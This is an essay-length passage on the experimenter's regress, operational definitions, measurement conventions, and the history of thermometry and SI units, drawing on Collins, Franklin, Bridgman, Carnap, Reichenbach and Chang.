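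Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that these failures could not settle the matter on their own. Experiments like this require skills that instructions cannot fully convey, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done one properly is to look at the result. But Weber and his critics disagreed about what the right result was. If there were waves to detect, the critics' bars were not working properly, and if there were none, something was wrong with Weber's. Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress.

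Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics who became Collins's main critic, describes the regress in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999) as a circle in which a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. *Experimenter’s Regress* (Voleti, 2021) compares it to a much older puzzle, the problem of the criterion. To sort true beliefs from false ones, we need a reliable method, but to know which methods are reliable, we seem to need some beliefs we already know are true.

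By about 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim, though he never accepted this. Collins argues that the way critics reported their results was a major reason. A cautious physicist who found nothing could only say that either there were no waves or he lacked the skill to detect them. Richard Garwin was the first to state in print, without such reservations, that Weber was wrong, and this seems to have encouraged others to do the same.

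Franklin thinks that physicists can avoid the regress by calibration, which means giving an instrument a signal they already understand and seeing whether it responds. Here they gave the bars small electrical pushes. A bar that registers very weak pushes should also register weak waves, and physicists can test its response to pushes without knowing whether there are any waves. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* reports that Franklin considers calibration a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them, while Collins holds that calibration can't do this alone and that an agreement essentially from outside the experiment ends the regress.

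Collins points out that Weber could have refused to accept an electrical push as a fair substitute for a gravitational wave. Some researchers also tested bars with the gravitational pull of rotating weights, but Weber could have objected that the pull of a nearby weight is not a wave either. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by making these objections.

Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, replies that the gravitational-wave experiments were "not at all typical", because physicists can usually be confident that the calibration signal is adequate. For instance, a chemist can check a spectrometer, which splits light into its colours, by pointing it at glowing hydrogen. She knows which colours to expect, and the light from an unknown gas differs from the test light only in its colours. This is a good answer for cases like the spectrometer. The chain of tests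 can end somewhere that nobody has a good reason to question, even though chemists at some point simply trusted their measurements of hydrogen without a further test.

Collins's own research on lasers supports this. He studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Some had great difficulty, but in a passage Franklin quotes, Collins wrote that there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not". The regress seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when scientists are unsure both whether a phenomenon exists and whether the calibration signal resembles it. Collins also denies ever calling Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. He and Franklin still disagree about whether the critics' evidence was enough to end the dispute or the efforts of people like Garwin were also needed.

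The dispute over whether anyone could detect gravitational waves ended on 14 September 2015, when two much more sensitive instruments picked up a signal. Each has arms four kilometres long and can register a change in their length of a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Physicists had made about half a dozen claims to have detected the waves since Weber's, and all had failed. The organisers had secretly added fake signals to the data to train the analysts, and Collins found that even in these exercises the analysts could not reach a conclusion by calculation alone, because they first had to agree on many assumptions. When he heard about the new signal on a Monday evening, he took it for another false alarm, but by Thursday morning he had decided that it was the "real thing".

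As a sociologist, Collins still tries to explain the physicists' agreement without saying that the waves were real. He observes that physicists can now judge a detector by whether it finds waves, which they could not do in Weber's time. This is true, but they also had strong evidence for the detection. The two instruments, about 3,000 kilometres apart, recorded the same pattern within about seven milliseconds of each other. In 2017 the instruments detected a collision between two neutron stars, and less than two seconds later a satellite picked up gamma rays from the same region of the sky.

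The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes a similar argument about microscopes by the philosopher Ian Hacking. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells with several kinds of microscope, including ordinary and electron ones. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different physical systems all produced the same false pattern. The entry acknowledges that we rely on theory to know that the microscopes are different, so independent confirmation still involves assumptions. But an error in our theory of light is unlikely to produce the same dots in an electron microscope.

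### Which claim to give up

A strict operationalist must hold that every scientific term needs an operational definition, because if a concept is nothing more than a set of operations, a term without operations expresses no concept. Skinner noticed that the doctrine doesn't meet its own standard. According to another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he complained that operationists had never rigorously defined their key term, "definition".

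Most researchers can drop this claim without changing how they work. Tolman could define hunger as time since feeding and leave "time" undefined, because everyone in his laboratory could read a clock. If two laboratories get different results because only one of them counts sugar water as food, they can then define "feeding" more carefully. Someone can always ask for another definition, but researchers only have to give one when the word causes a problem. The regress argument therefore refutes the demand that every term have an operational definition, not the use of operational definitions, and it does so only if we also reject circular definitions and endless chains.

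Bridgman seems to have accepted something like this. As early as 1927, he wrote that physicists treat the time of events close to a clock as "ultimately simple" and don't analyse it any further. He later said that "operational analysis can always be pushed to the point where sharpness disappears", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whose work the same entry discusses, believes that psychologists who offered operational definitions were only "partially and temporarily specifying" how they used their terms.

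Some philosophers wanted a more principled place to stop the regress. Wilson, in *A Note on Operationism*, uses "definitionalist" for someone who thinks we can define all scientific terms on the basis of observation. On this view, the chain of definitions might end with words like "red" and "warm". These words don't get their meaning from a measuring procedure, so a definitionalist is no longer a strict operationalist. Popper would have objected to this view, because he denied that anyone can satisfactorily describe an operation in theory-free words.

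Even if we accept words like "soluble", they are hard to define completely. Suppose "soluble" means "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a wooden match that burned up without touching water would count as soluble. In the 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed defining "soluble" only for things that someone has put in water, and leaving other cases open for now. According to Green, Carnap also gave up on complete definitions because a term can apply to an unlimited number of cases. Hempel saw this incompleteness as an advantage, because complete definitions would leave nothing to discover.

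We could also allow circular definitions. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are circular because each gives one number in terms of the other, and x could be anything. The equations x = 2y and y = x − 3 are also circular, but only x = 6 and y = 3 satisfy both. So circular definitions can determine something if they contain independent information. For length and temperature, that information would come from experiments with rods and thermometers. This answer is promising for anyone who already has a rough idea of what length is, but it is much less useful to a strict operationalist, because nobody can carry out the experiments without first understanding the instructions.

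The remaining option is to deny that every operational definition contains a scientific term. An instructor can show a student how to measure a bench with a rod without saying anything, and participants in a 1945 debate about operationism discussed whether this kind of pointing can end the chain. Pointing would have suited Bridgman, who thought of operations as things he did himself and described the checking involved as "private as my toothache". But the student has to work out which parts of the demonstration matter. She may not realise that the rod has to be at a certain temperature, and the instructor can't easily point to that.

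## Stopping the regress at agreement, pointing or convention

Most defenders of operational definitions thought the chain of definitions ends at something people can do, see or agree on without taking another measurement, but they disagreed about what that is.

### Agreement

In 1945 *Psychological Review* published a symposium on operationism. According to Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring organised it. The six contributors received eleven questions, including how scientists limit the infinite regress that operational definitions could logically form. Only three contributors answered that question, and Green summarises their replies. Boring held that the regress ends when people reach agreement. Herbert Feigl, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, held that it ends in an ostensive definition, which explains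 a word by pointing to an example. Bridgman answered that the regress is "not infinite" but "semi-convergent".

Mathematicians use "semi-convergent" for some sums that never settle on a value but are still useful. In the sum 1 − 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.006 + 0.0024 − …, each number, ignoring its sign, is the one before it multiplied by 1/10, then 2/10, then 3/10 and so on. At first the numbers shrink, and the running total gets closer to the quantity a physicist wants to calculate. Once the multiplier passes 10/10, the numbers grow, and adding more of them moves the total away from that quantity. If Bridgman had this in mind, he thought analysing a term makes it clearer up to a point, and that a sensible physicist stops there. This fits his remark that analysis can always reach a point where sharpness disappears.

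Boring's answer describes laboratory life well, but people can agree and still be wrong. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, called N-rays, which does not exist. He detected them in a dark room by watching a faint light get slightly brighter, and dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the same thing. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, but Blondlot went on finding them in the same places.

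Boring could reply that these scientists agreed about what "brighter" means, which was enough to end the chain of definitions. They were mistaken in thinking that the light had got brighter. So agreement can settle the meaning of a word without settling whether anyone has applied it correctly. This is a fair defence of Boring's answer to the definitional regress, but it does not stop the validation regress.

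### Telling two things apart

Boring's student S. S. Stevens looked for something more basic than agreement. In 1939 he proposed that operations form a hierarchy, and that people who disagree about one operation should turn to a simpler one. If two observers can't agree on whether a man is angry, perhaps they can agree on whether he is violent. If not, they may agree that his movements are swift and sudden, or at least that he moved. The simplest operation is discrimination, or telling two things apart. Stevens believed that science is impossible for people who can't agree even on that, but he added that people usually reach agreement well before that level.

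Wood's trick was a test of this kind. Blondlot and his colleagues agreed about N-rays, but Blondlot couldn't tell whether the prism was there, and that failure outweighed any number of matching reports.

Another of Boring's students, Douglas McGregor, used discrimination to define length. Verhaegh explains that, for McGregor, an object is 10 centimetres long when an observer, under specified conditions, can detect no difference between it and 10 centimetres of the scale. Suppose the observer can detect only differences of at least 0.1 millimetres, and that three rods are 100.00, 100.06 and 100.12 millimetres long. She can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but she can tell the first from the third. If "equal" means that she detects no difference, the first and third rods both equal the second but don't equal each other.

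Numbers don't behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives this difference as one example of how arithmetic can go beyond what people observe when they compare objects. Anyone who describes the rods with numbers therefore assumes that the rods have more definite lengths than she can discriminate. Her ability to discriminate between rods gives her evidence about length, but not the whole concept.

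According to Verhaegh, Stevens very successfully spread operationism among psychologists, but Bridgman and Skinner objected to his version of it. Bridgman complained to a colleague that it was "just plain twisted". Skinner wrote to Stevens in 1935 that it was far more important to find out what happens when an organism discriminates, and which properties it uses to sort things into classes.

### Pointing

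Skinner's question also matters for Feigl's answer. A father points at a tomato and says "red". His daughter might think "red" means round, edible or tomato. He can rule these out by pointing at a red bus and a red sock, but she can't learn from any list of examples alone whether a rust-coloured brick counts as red. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil thinks he is carrying on in the same way, and everything his teacher has shown him fits his rule as well as hers.

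The best reply is that learners rarely make this mistake. People have similar eyes and brains, so most children who have seen the tomato, the bus and the sock will apply "red" to the same new things, and other people correct those who don't. Pointing works because of these shared habits, which psychologists can study.

The reply is weaker when a new case differs greatly from the examples. Someone who learned the word "intelligent" by having clever people pointed out to her may be unsure whether it applies to a program that plays chess brilliantly and does nothing else. Her friends may disagree about it too, and pointing at more clever people won't help.

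### Definitions with gaps

In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) accepted that explaining terms through other terms "must terminate at some point". He stopped at terms like "red", which a person with normal colour vision can apply to a nearby object after a quick look. He excluded "an electric field of such and such a strength" because nobody can apply it without instruments. Carnap admitted that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of term. He also regarded the choice of basic terms as a convention and denied that they had to describe ultimate facts.

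His next problem was how to get from these words to the rest of science. Because an ordinary definition of "soluble" gave the wrong answer for the burnt match, Carnap replaced such definitions with what he called reduction sentences. The one for "soluble" is:

If x is in water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.

In symbols, this is W(x,t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x,t)). A sugar lump that dissolved in tea is soluble, and a pebble that stayed whole in a pond is not. For the burnt match, W(x,t) is never true, so the sentence leaves open whether the match was soluble.

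Chemists can narrow this gap with a law that two pieces of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been in water without dissolving, so the match was insoluble. Chemists still can't call a substance soluble or insoluble if nobody has ever put any of it in water. Carnap didn't want to close the gap with a definition, because chemists would then have to decide such cases arbitrarily and might have to withdraw the definition later. He thought they could instead add new reduction sentences as they learned more.

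The approach also helps with Bridgman's problem of several methods for one concept. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, how far it turns a magnetic needle, or how much silver or hydrogen it separates from a solution. If they introduce "current" as a new word with a single reduction sentence about the needle, they have only adopted a convention, which can't be false. If they add a second sentence about silver, they also commit themselves to the claim that a given turn of the needle goes with a given amount of silver per minute, which an experiment could refute.

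So physicists can use one word for both methods as long as this claim holds. If it fails, they have to withdraw or restrict one of the sentences, and Carnap's method gives them no way to choose which. His picture of a meaning that only grows is then too optimistic.

### Conventions about heat, time and length

The physicist Ernst Mach thought that in some cases like this there is nothing to discover. Suppose a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at two fixed points, and we divide the space between those points into equal parts on each. The two will disagree in between, because the liquids expand at different and changing rates. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would already have to know which rises in temperature are equal. Mach argued in 1896 that no rises in temperature are equal until people choose a standard liquid, and he called such a choice a principle of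 coordination. But experimenters already had grounds for choosing, because the Frenchman Victor Regnault had found reasons to prefer some thermometers to others half a century earlier.

Henri Poincaré, a French mathematician, took a similar view of time. Nobody can put Monday next to Tuesday to see whether they are equally long. We could define equal times by one woman's heartbeats, but then the planets would slow down whenever her heart sped up. No observation would prove this definition false, but it would make astronomy very complicated. Poincaré believed that scientists prefer other clocks because they unconsciously want simple descriptions, not because some times are equal in nature.

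The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued for conventions using the example of a measuring rod. We assume that a rod stays the same length when we carry it from one town to another. If heat makes it longer, we can find out, because heat affects steel and wood differently. But suppose a force multiplied all lengths in the second town by f, whatever the material. A table of length a and a rod of length b would become fa and fb. The table would still measure fa/fb = a/b rods, so no measurement with rods could reveal the force.

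Reichenbach concluded that "a measuring rod retains its length when transported" is a coordinative definition, a rule that people adopt to connect the word "length" with physical objects, and so is neither true nor false. He thought such rules give only part of a term's meaning and supplement definitions that explain the term through other concepts. A conventionalist, unlike a strict operationalist, can therefore measure one quantity in several ways. *Coordination and Measurement* emphasises that in Reichenbach's early work, from 1920, some of these principles are preconditions for picking out a quantity. If so, we can't identify length first and choose a rule for measuring it afterwards.

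A realist can answer that we have no reason to believe in a force we can't detect, and that the simplest explanation of why rods keep matching is that their lengths don't change. Reichenbach would have called this a preference for simple descriptions. They therefore disagree about whether simplicity is evidence of truth or just a convenience, and more measurements with rods can't resolve that.

### The metre and the kilogram

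The International System of Units contains the most thoroughly worked-out conventions of this kind. Until 1960 the standard metre was a metal bar. Since 1983 a metre has been the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so light in a vacuum travels at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second by definition. A physicist who times light over a measured distance in a vacuum and gets a different speed must have mismeasured the distance or the time.

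She can still discover facts about light. Suppose light took longer to travel along a steel bar pointing north than along the same bar pointing east. Under the definition, she would have to say that the bar was longer when it pointed north, but she would have made a remarkable discovery however she described it.

To find out whether a bar is a metre long, she can use a laser. Dividing the speed of light by the laser's frequency gives its wavelength. For a common red laser, this is 299,792,458 ÷ 473.6 trillion, or about 633 billionths of a metre, so a metre contains about 1.58 million wavelengths. She has to measure the frequency against an atomic clock, take the bar's temperature, and allow for the air, which slows light by nearly three parts in ten thousand. The old circle of length and temperature still affects how accurately she can measure the bar, but not what "metre" means.

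Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. It is now defined by fixing the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Realising this definition means producing an object or procedure that approximately satisfies it, a task that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as highly dependent on theory.

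One way to do it is with a Kibble balance, in which a coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field. The experimenter adjusts the current I until the magnetic force holds up a weight, so that mg = BLI, where m is the mass of the weight, g the strength of gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire. Because B and L are hard to measure accurately, she then takes the weight off and moves the coil at speed v, which produces a voltage V = BLv. Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates B and L, leaving m = VI/(gv). Two quantum effects let her express V times I in terms of frequencies and the Planck constant, but she still has to measure the coil's speed and the gravity in her laboratory.

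Other laboratories realise the kilogram by calculating the number of atoms in an almost perfect sphere of silicon. The new definition isn't strictly operational, because it doesn't specify either procedure. Under Bridgman's original rule, the balance and the sphere would define two kilograms, but conventionalists can regard them as two attempts to realise the same one. When laboratories compared results after 2019, the values differed by more than the estimated errors could explain, and the laboratories agreed to use a consensus value for the time being. Boring would have recognised this reliance on agreement, although the laboratories were agreeing on a temporary estimate and not on what "kilogram" means.

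The chain of definitions stops. The kilogram depends on the metre and the second, the metre depends on the second, and a second is the time taken by 9,192,631,770 cycles of a certain radiation from caesium atoms. If someone asks what caesium is, the answer comes from atomic theory, not from another unit.

### Replacing a convention

If a convention can't be mistaken, scientists' talk of improving their standards is puzzling. Over about a century, the official copies of the kilogram cylinder gained roughly 50 micrograms on average compared with the original. The original was always exactly one kilogram by definition, so the copies must have got heavier. But the scientists who maintain such standards took seriously the possibility that the original had got lighter. Realists can easily explain this, because they hold that the cylinder's mass doesn't depend on what anyone stipulates and that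 a good standard tracks mass.

A conventionalist can reply that many improvements, such as a better laser, change how a unit is realised but leave its definition alone. A definition can also be inconvenient without being false. When the kilogram was defined as the mass of a cylinder in Paris, the loss of a speck of metal from that cylinder would have meant, awkwardly, that everything else in the universe had gained mass.

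The most convincing reply is that the metrologists had stipulated only the unit, not the quantity. "Mass" also gets its meaning from the laws of mechanics, so anyone who understands those laws can ask whether the cylinder's mass has changed. Reichenbach could accept this, since he never thought a coordinative definition gave a term its whole meaning. But then convention ends the regress only with help from a theory, and physicists revise theories in response to evidence.

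The metrologists chose the new standard to keep the kilogram the same size, so the choice was not arbitrary. They first measured the Planck constant as accurately as they could in terms of the old kilogram, then fixed it at that value. After the change, the mass of the cylinder that had defined the kilogram became a measured quantity, with an initial uncertainty of about 10 micrograms.

The 1945 symposium also included the question of what it can mean to improve a test if there is no standard outside it. According to Green, Boring answered that one can show the test to be equivalent to something else, which helps only if that other thing is more trustworthy. Feigl thought that a first definition begins a "long labor of adjustment and redefinition", and Bridgman thought it begins a "spiral approximation". Their answers fit the kilogram better, since metrologists used the cylinder to measure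 the constant and then used the constant to measure the cylinder.

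## Letting measurements correct one another over time

Feigl and Bridgman expected definitions to improve through repeated correction, but neither explained how a circular process could make progress. The philosopher Hasok Chang later found an explanation in the history of the thermometer. He accepts that theories and measurements depend on each other, but argues that this circularity is harmless as long as each round of correction improves on the last.

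### The thermometer circle

A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. As Mach saw, we can't check this unless we already know which rises in temperature are equal. Using a theory of heat to calculate how mercury should expand doesn't solve the problem, because physicists test theories of heat with thermometers. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being "completely stuck" at this point.

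In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2013) uses mass to illustrate a general difficulty called the coordination problem. We need a reliable way to measure mass before we can test a theory of it, but to show that a method is reliable, we need to know how mass is related to force and motion, which is what the theory was supposed to tell us.

Chang calls his solution epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then use what they learn to correct the standard. The first standard only has to be good enough to get the investigation going.

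### From warm hands to fixed points

The first standard of temperature was how warm or cold things felt. In the early 1600s, experimenters built thermoscopes, glass tubes without a numbered scale in which the level of a liquid changed with temperature. They trusted these devices because the level usually changed when things felt warmer or colder, so they relied on their sensations being roughly right.

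People soon used thermoscopes to correct their sensations of hot and cold. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading for the same water. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early instrument to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer.

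Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, objects that the sensations were never wrong, because how warm something feels is a different property from its temperature. A metal block and a wooden block left outside overnight have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. This is a fair point about the sensations, but people also drew conclusions from them, such as that wells cool down in summer, and the thermoscope showed that these conclusions were false.

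To put numbers on a thermoscope, experimenters needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They could look for these without a numbered scale, by checking whether the liquid returned to the same mark each time ice melted or water boiled. But they had to trust that the instrument had not changed between checks.

Experimenters with better instruments then found that the boiling point of water was not quite fixed. Water boils at a temperature about 10 °C lower on a 3,000-metre mountain than at sea level, and in a very clean glass vessel it can heat several degrees past its normal boiling point before it boils. Experimenters kept the boiling point as a reference but specified the air pressure, and they put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. They had discovered the problem using thermometers calibrated to the earlier, less precise boiling point.

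### Comparing thermometers with themselves

Thermometers set to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam can disagree widely in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name.

In 1772 the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometer fluids. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water and calculated the temperature the mixture should have. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, equal amounts of water at the two extremes should give 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury.

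But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton thought the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, and the mineralogist René-Just Haüy thought they were colder. Each relied on a different theory of heat, and they had no independent thermometer to settle the matter.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers did not, because the glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal glass read 360.5. Regnault also compared two air thermometers, one filled at about three-quarters of the other's pressure, and they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. But a thermometer containing sulphur dioxide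 differed from an air thermometer by nearly three degrees at around 320 °C.

Regnault avoided De Luc's assumption about water, but he still had to assume that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this assumption, and that we make it because we can't accept as real anything that violates it. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to measure the air temperature in the thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error in this measurement hardly mattered.

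Regnault's test could not show that air expands evenly, because two air thermometers could agree perfectly and both be wrong. He might also have found two types of thermometer that each passed the test but disagreed with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls such agreement a minimal condition for treating something as measurable, and adds that Regnault still had to judge when the agreement was good enough. Tal nevertheless uses the case to argue against conventionalists like Mach, because Regnault based his choice on experiments. "What a mercury thermometer reads" is a single standard only if we also specify the glass.

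### Kelvin's absolute scales

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but wanted a scale that did not depend on air or any other substance. His 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* described the air scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, such as a boiler, and releases heat to something cold. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on those two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air.

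Thomson first proposed to make every degree worth the same amount of work. But this relied on Carnot's assumption that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, and by 1851 James Joule had persuaded him that some of the heat turns into work. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

A perfect engine running between steam and melting ice would take in 1,366 joules of heat from the steam for every 1,000 it gave out to the ice. The temperature of steam is therefore 1.366 times that of melting ice. If we also set the difference between them at 100 degrees, ice melts at about 273 and water boils at about 373.

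Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled. An ideal gas would not cool, and a thermometer containing one would show absolute temperature exactly, so they could use the cooling of a real gas to work out how to correct a real gas thermometer. For air, the correction was about 0.03 degrees at 20 °C and 0.4 degrees at 300 °C. Regnault's standard had been very good, and physicists now had a reason to think so besides its self-consistency. But Thomson and Joule had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the reasoning was still circular.

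### Why some circles converge

Measurements of length and temperature depend on each other, and we can calculate whether using one to correct the other improves them. Suppose we warm a steel bar by 10 degrees, and our thermometer is wrong by 1%, or 0.1 degrees. Steel grows by about 12 parts per million per degree, so when we correct the bar's length for temperature, we are wrong by only 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 parts per million.

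Suppose we use this bar to make a better thermometer and, in the worst case, pass on the bar's whole error. The new thermometer is wrong by 1.2 parts per million instead of 1%. If we use it to correct the bar again, the bar's error falls to about 0.00014 parts per million. Each round multiplies the error by k = 0.000012 × 10 = 0.00012. In general, an error of e becomes ke, then k²e, then k³e, and it shrinks towards zero whenever k is between −1 and 1.

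Other circles lead away from the answer. The equations x = 2y and y = x − 3 have only one solution, x = 6 and y = 3. If we guess that x is 7, the second equation gives y = 4, and the first then gives x = 8. The next round gives x = 10, because the error doubles each time. If we instead use the equations in the opposite direction, taking y as half of x and then x as y + 3, we go from 7 to 6.5 and then to 6.25, halving the error each time. So even when a circle contains the right answer, we have to go round it in a direction in which errors shrink.

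Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier went round the thermometer circle in such a direction in 1887. They described a real gas by the equation pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is its pressure, v its volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ a small correction. The results of Joule and Thomson's experiments gave

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the temperature of melting ice. To find T, we need φ, and to find φ, we need T. We can begin by using the uncorrected air thermometer reading for T. If it is wrong by 0.1% near the melting point of ice, which is about a quarter of a degree, φ is wrong by about 0.3%. But φ is itself only about a thousandth, so the new value of T is wrong by just a thousandth of a degree. Chang adds that one small correction is not enough. Physicists also have to check that the corrections keep shrinking, and that thermometers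 containing different gases end up on the same scale.

Repeated correction removes only the errors that shrink with each round. If our figure of 12 parts per million is 10% too high, we reintroduce the same error each time we correct the bar's length. A better ruler helps us space the marks on an alcohol thermometer, but the alcohol still expands unevenly. Repetition also can't determine whether there should be 100 degrees between melting ice and steam, as on the Celsius scale, or 180, as on the Fahrenheit scale, because people have to choose the unit.

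### A furnace hotter than the Sun

Mercury freezes at about −40° (Celsius or Fahrenheit) and boils at about 675°F, so scientists needed other ways to measure temperatures outside that range. In Siberia in the 1730s or early 1740s, the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F without realising that his mercury had frozen. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, which produces an electric current that depends on temperature, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The modern figure is −38.8°C.

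Extending the scale upwards went much worse. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were and noticed that clay shrinks permanently when fired. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains that he made pieces of clay to fit the wide end of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, the shrunken piece slid further in, and he read the heat off a scale along the side.

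This gave Wedgwood a scale for fires but no way to compare it with Fahrenheit's. In *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), he reported linking the two scales with a piece of silver, whose expansion he could measure at both lower and higher temperatures. Each division of the silver scale was worth 20¼°F between 50°F and the boiling point of water, and 20°F up to the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F.

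He then heated the silver and the clay together in a large oven. At one temperature the silver read 66 divisions, which he converted to 66 × 20 + 50 = 1,370°F, and the clay read 2¼. At a higher temperature the silver read 92, or 1,890°F, and the clay read 6¼. Four clay degrees therefore equalled 520°F, so one equalled 130°F, and zero on the clay scale was 1,077½°F. The hottest fire in his small air furnace had reached 160 clay degrees, which by his conversion was about 21,877°F, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

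Wedgwood had followed something very like Bridgman's overlap rule, since his silver agreed with mercury where he could use both. But he had measured a relationship over four clay degrees and extended it to 160. His silver readings were already wrong, too, because silver melts at 1,763°F and a solid piece can't have been at 1,890°F.

The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau compared the clay with an expanding platinum bar and cut the value of a clay degree from 130°F to 62.5°F. In 1830 the English chemist John Frederic Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids*, pointed out that this moved the start of the clay scale down to 517°F. Wedgwood had defined that point as a red heat visible in daylight, but mercury boils above 517°F without glowing. Guyton's figure also implied that cast iron melts at 8,696°F. Wedgwood had put it at 17,977°F, and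 Daniell's own experiments with expanding metal gave 3,479°F.

Daniell had some independent support. The French chemists Clément and Desormes had estimated the temperature of hot iron from the amount of ice it melted, and got 3,164°F for cast iron about to melt. Daniell did not know of their work when he did his experiments. He calculated that a clay degree should have been worth about 20°F.

No single conversion from clay degrees to Fahrenheit would have worked. Sir James Hall corrected Wedgwood's clay reading for melting silver from 28 to 22. With that correction and modern temperatures, a clay degree equals about 33°F between red heat and the melting point of silver, but only 3 or 4°F between the melting points of silver and cast iron.

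Chang points out that the critics' methods were no better established than Wedgwood's. Daniell had to assume that metal expands evenly, and Clément and Desormes that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. According to the NYU notes, he thinks the "main strength" of these methods was that they agreed with each other. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never take it into dry dock. The critics likewise had no secure method to start from, but their methods gave roughly similar results, and Wedgwood's disagreed with all of them.

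### Readings and results

Tal and other recent philosophers of measurement distinguish what an instrument shows from what a scientist concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first an indication and the second an outcome. Suppose a surveyor's steel tape is correct at 20 °C, and at 35 °C it reads 50.000 metres along a wall. Steel expands by about 12 parts per million per degree, so the tape has stretched by 180 parts per million, or 9 millimetres over its length, and the wall is 50.009 metres long. If she knows the tape's temperature only to within two degrees, that length is uncertain by about a millimetre.

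The surveyor needs a model of the tape, the wall and the weather to get from the reading to the result. A different model would give a different result from the same reading. On this account, a good result has to fit what we already know about the quantity and agree with the results of other instruments once we have corrected each of them. We can therefore tell that a thermometer is wrong without comparing it with temperature itself, because its corrected readings don't fit with everything else we know.

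The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks of measurement as narrowing down possibilities. A theory specifies the states an object could be in, and a reading rules most of them out. He argues that scientists cannot answer the questions "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" separately, and that they work out both answers together.

Van Fraassen also suggests two ways to look at the history. We can use modern physics to explain that Regnault's air thermometers worked so well because the molecules of a thin gas hardly affect each other. We can also take Regnault's position and see that he had good reasons to prefer air even though he didn't know this. The circle seems vicious only if we insist on a starting point that assumes nothing.

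### Does agreement show truth?

Methods can agree and still share an error. Cast iron melts at about 2,100 to 2,190°F, so Daniell's figure was more than 1,200 degrees too high and Clément and Desormes's was almost 1,000 too high. Metals expand more and absorb more heat per degree as they get hotter, so either method will overestimate high temperatures if these rates are assumed to be constant. This may partly explain the errors. The agreement between the two methods was good evidence against 17,977°F but much weaker evidence that the melting point was near 3,300°F.

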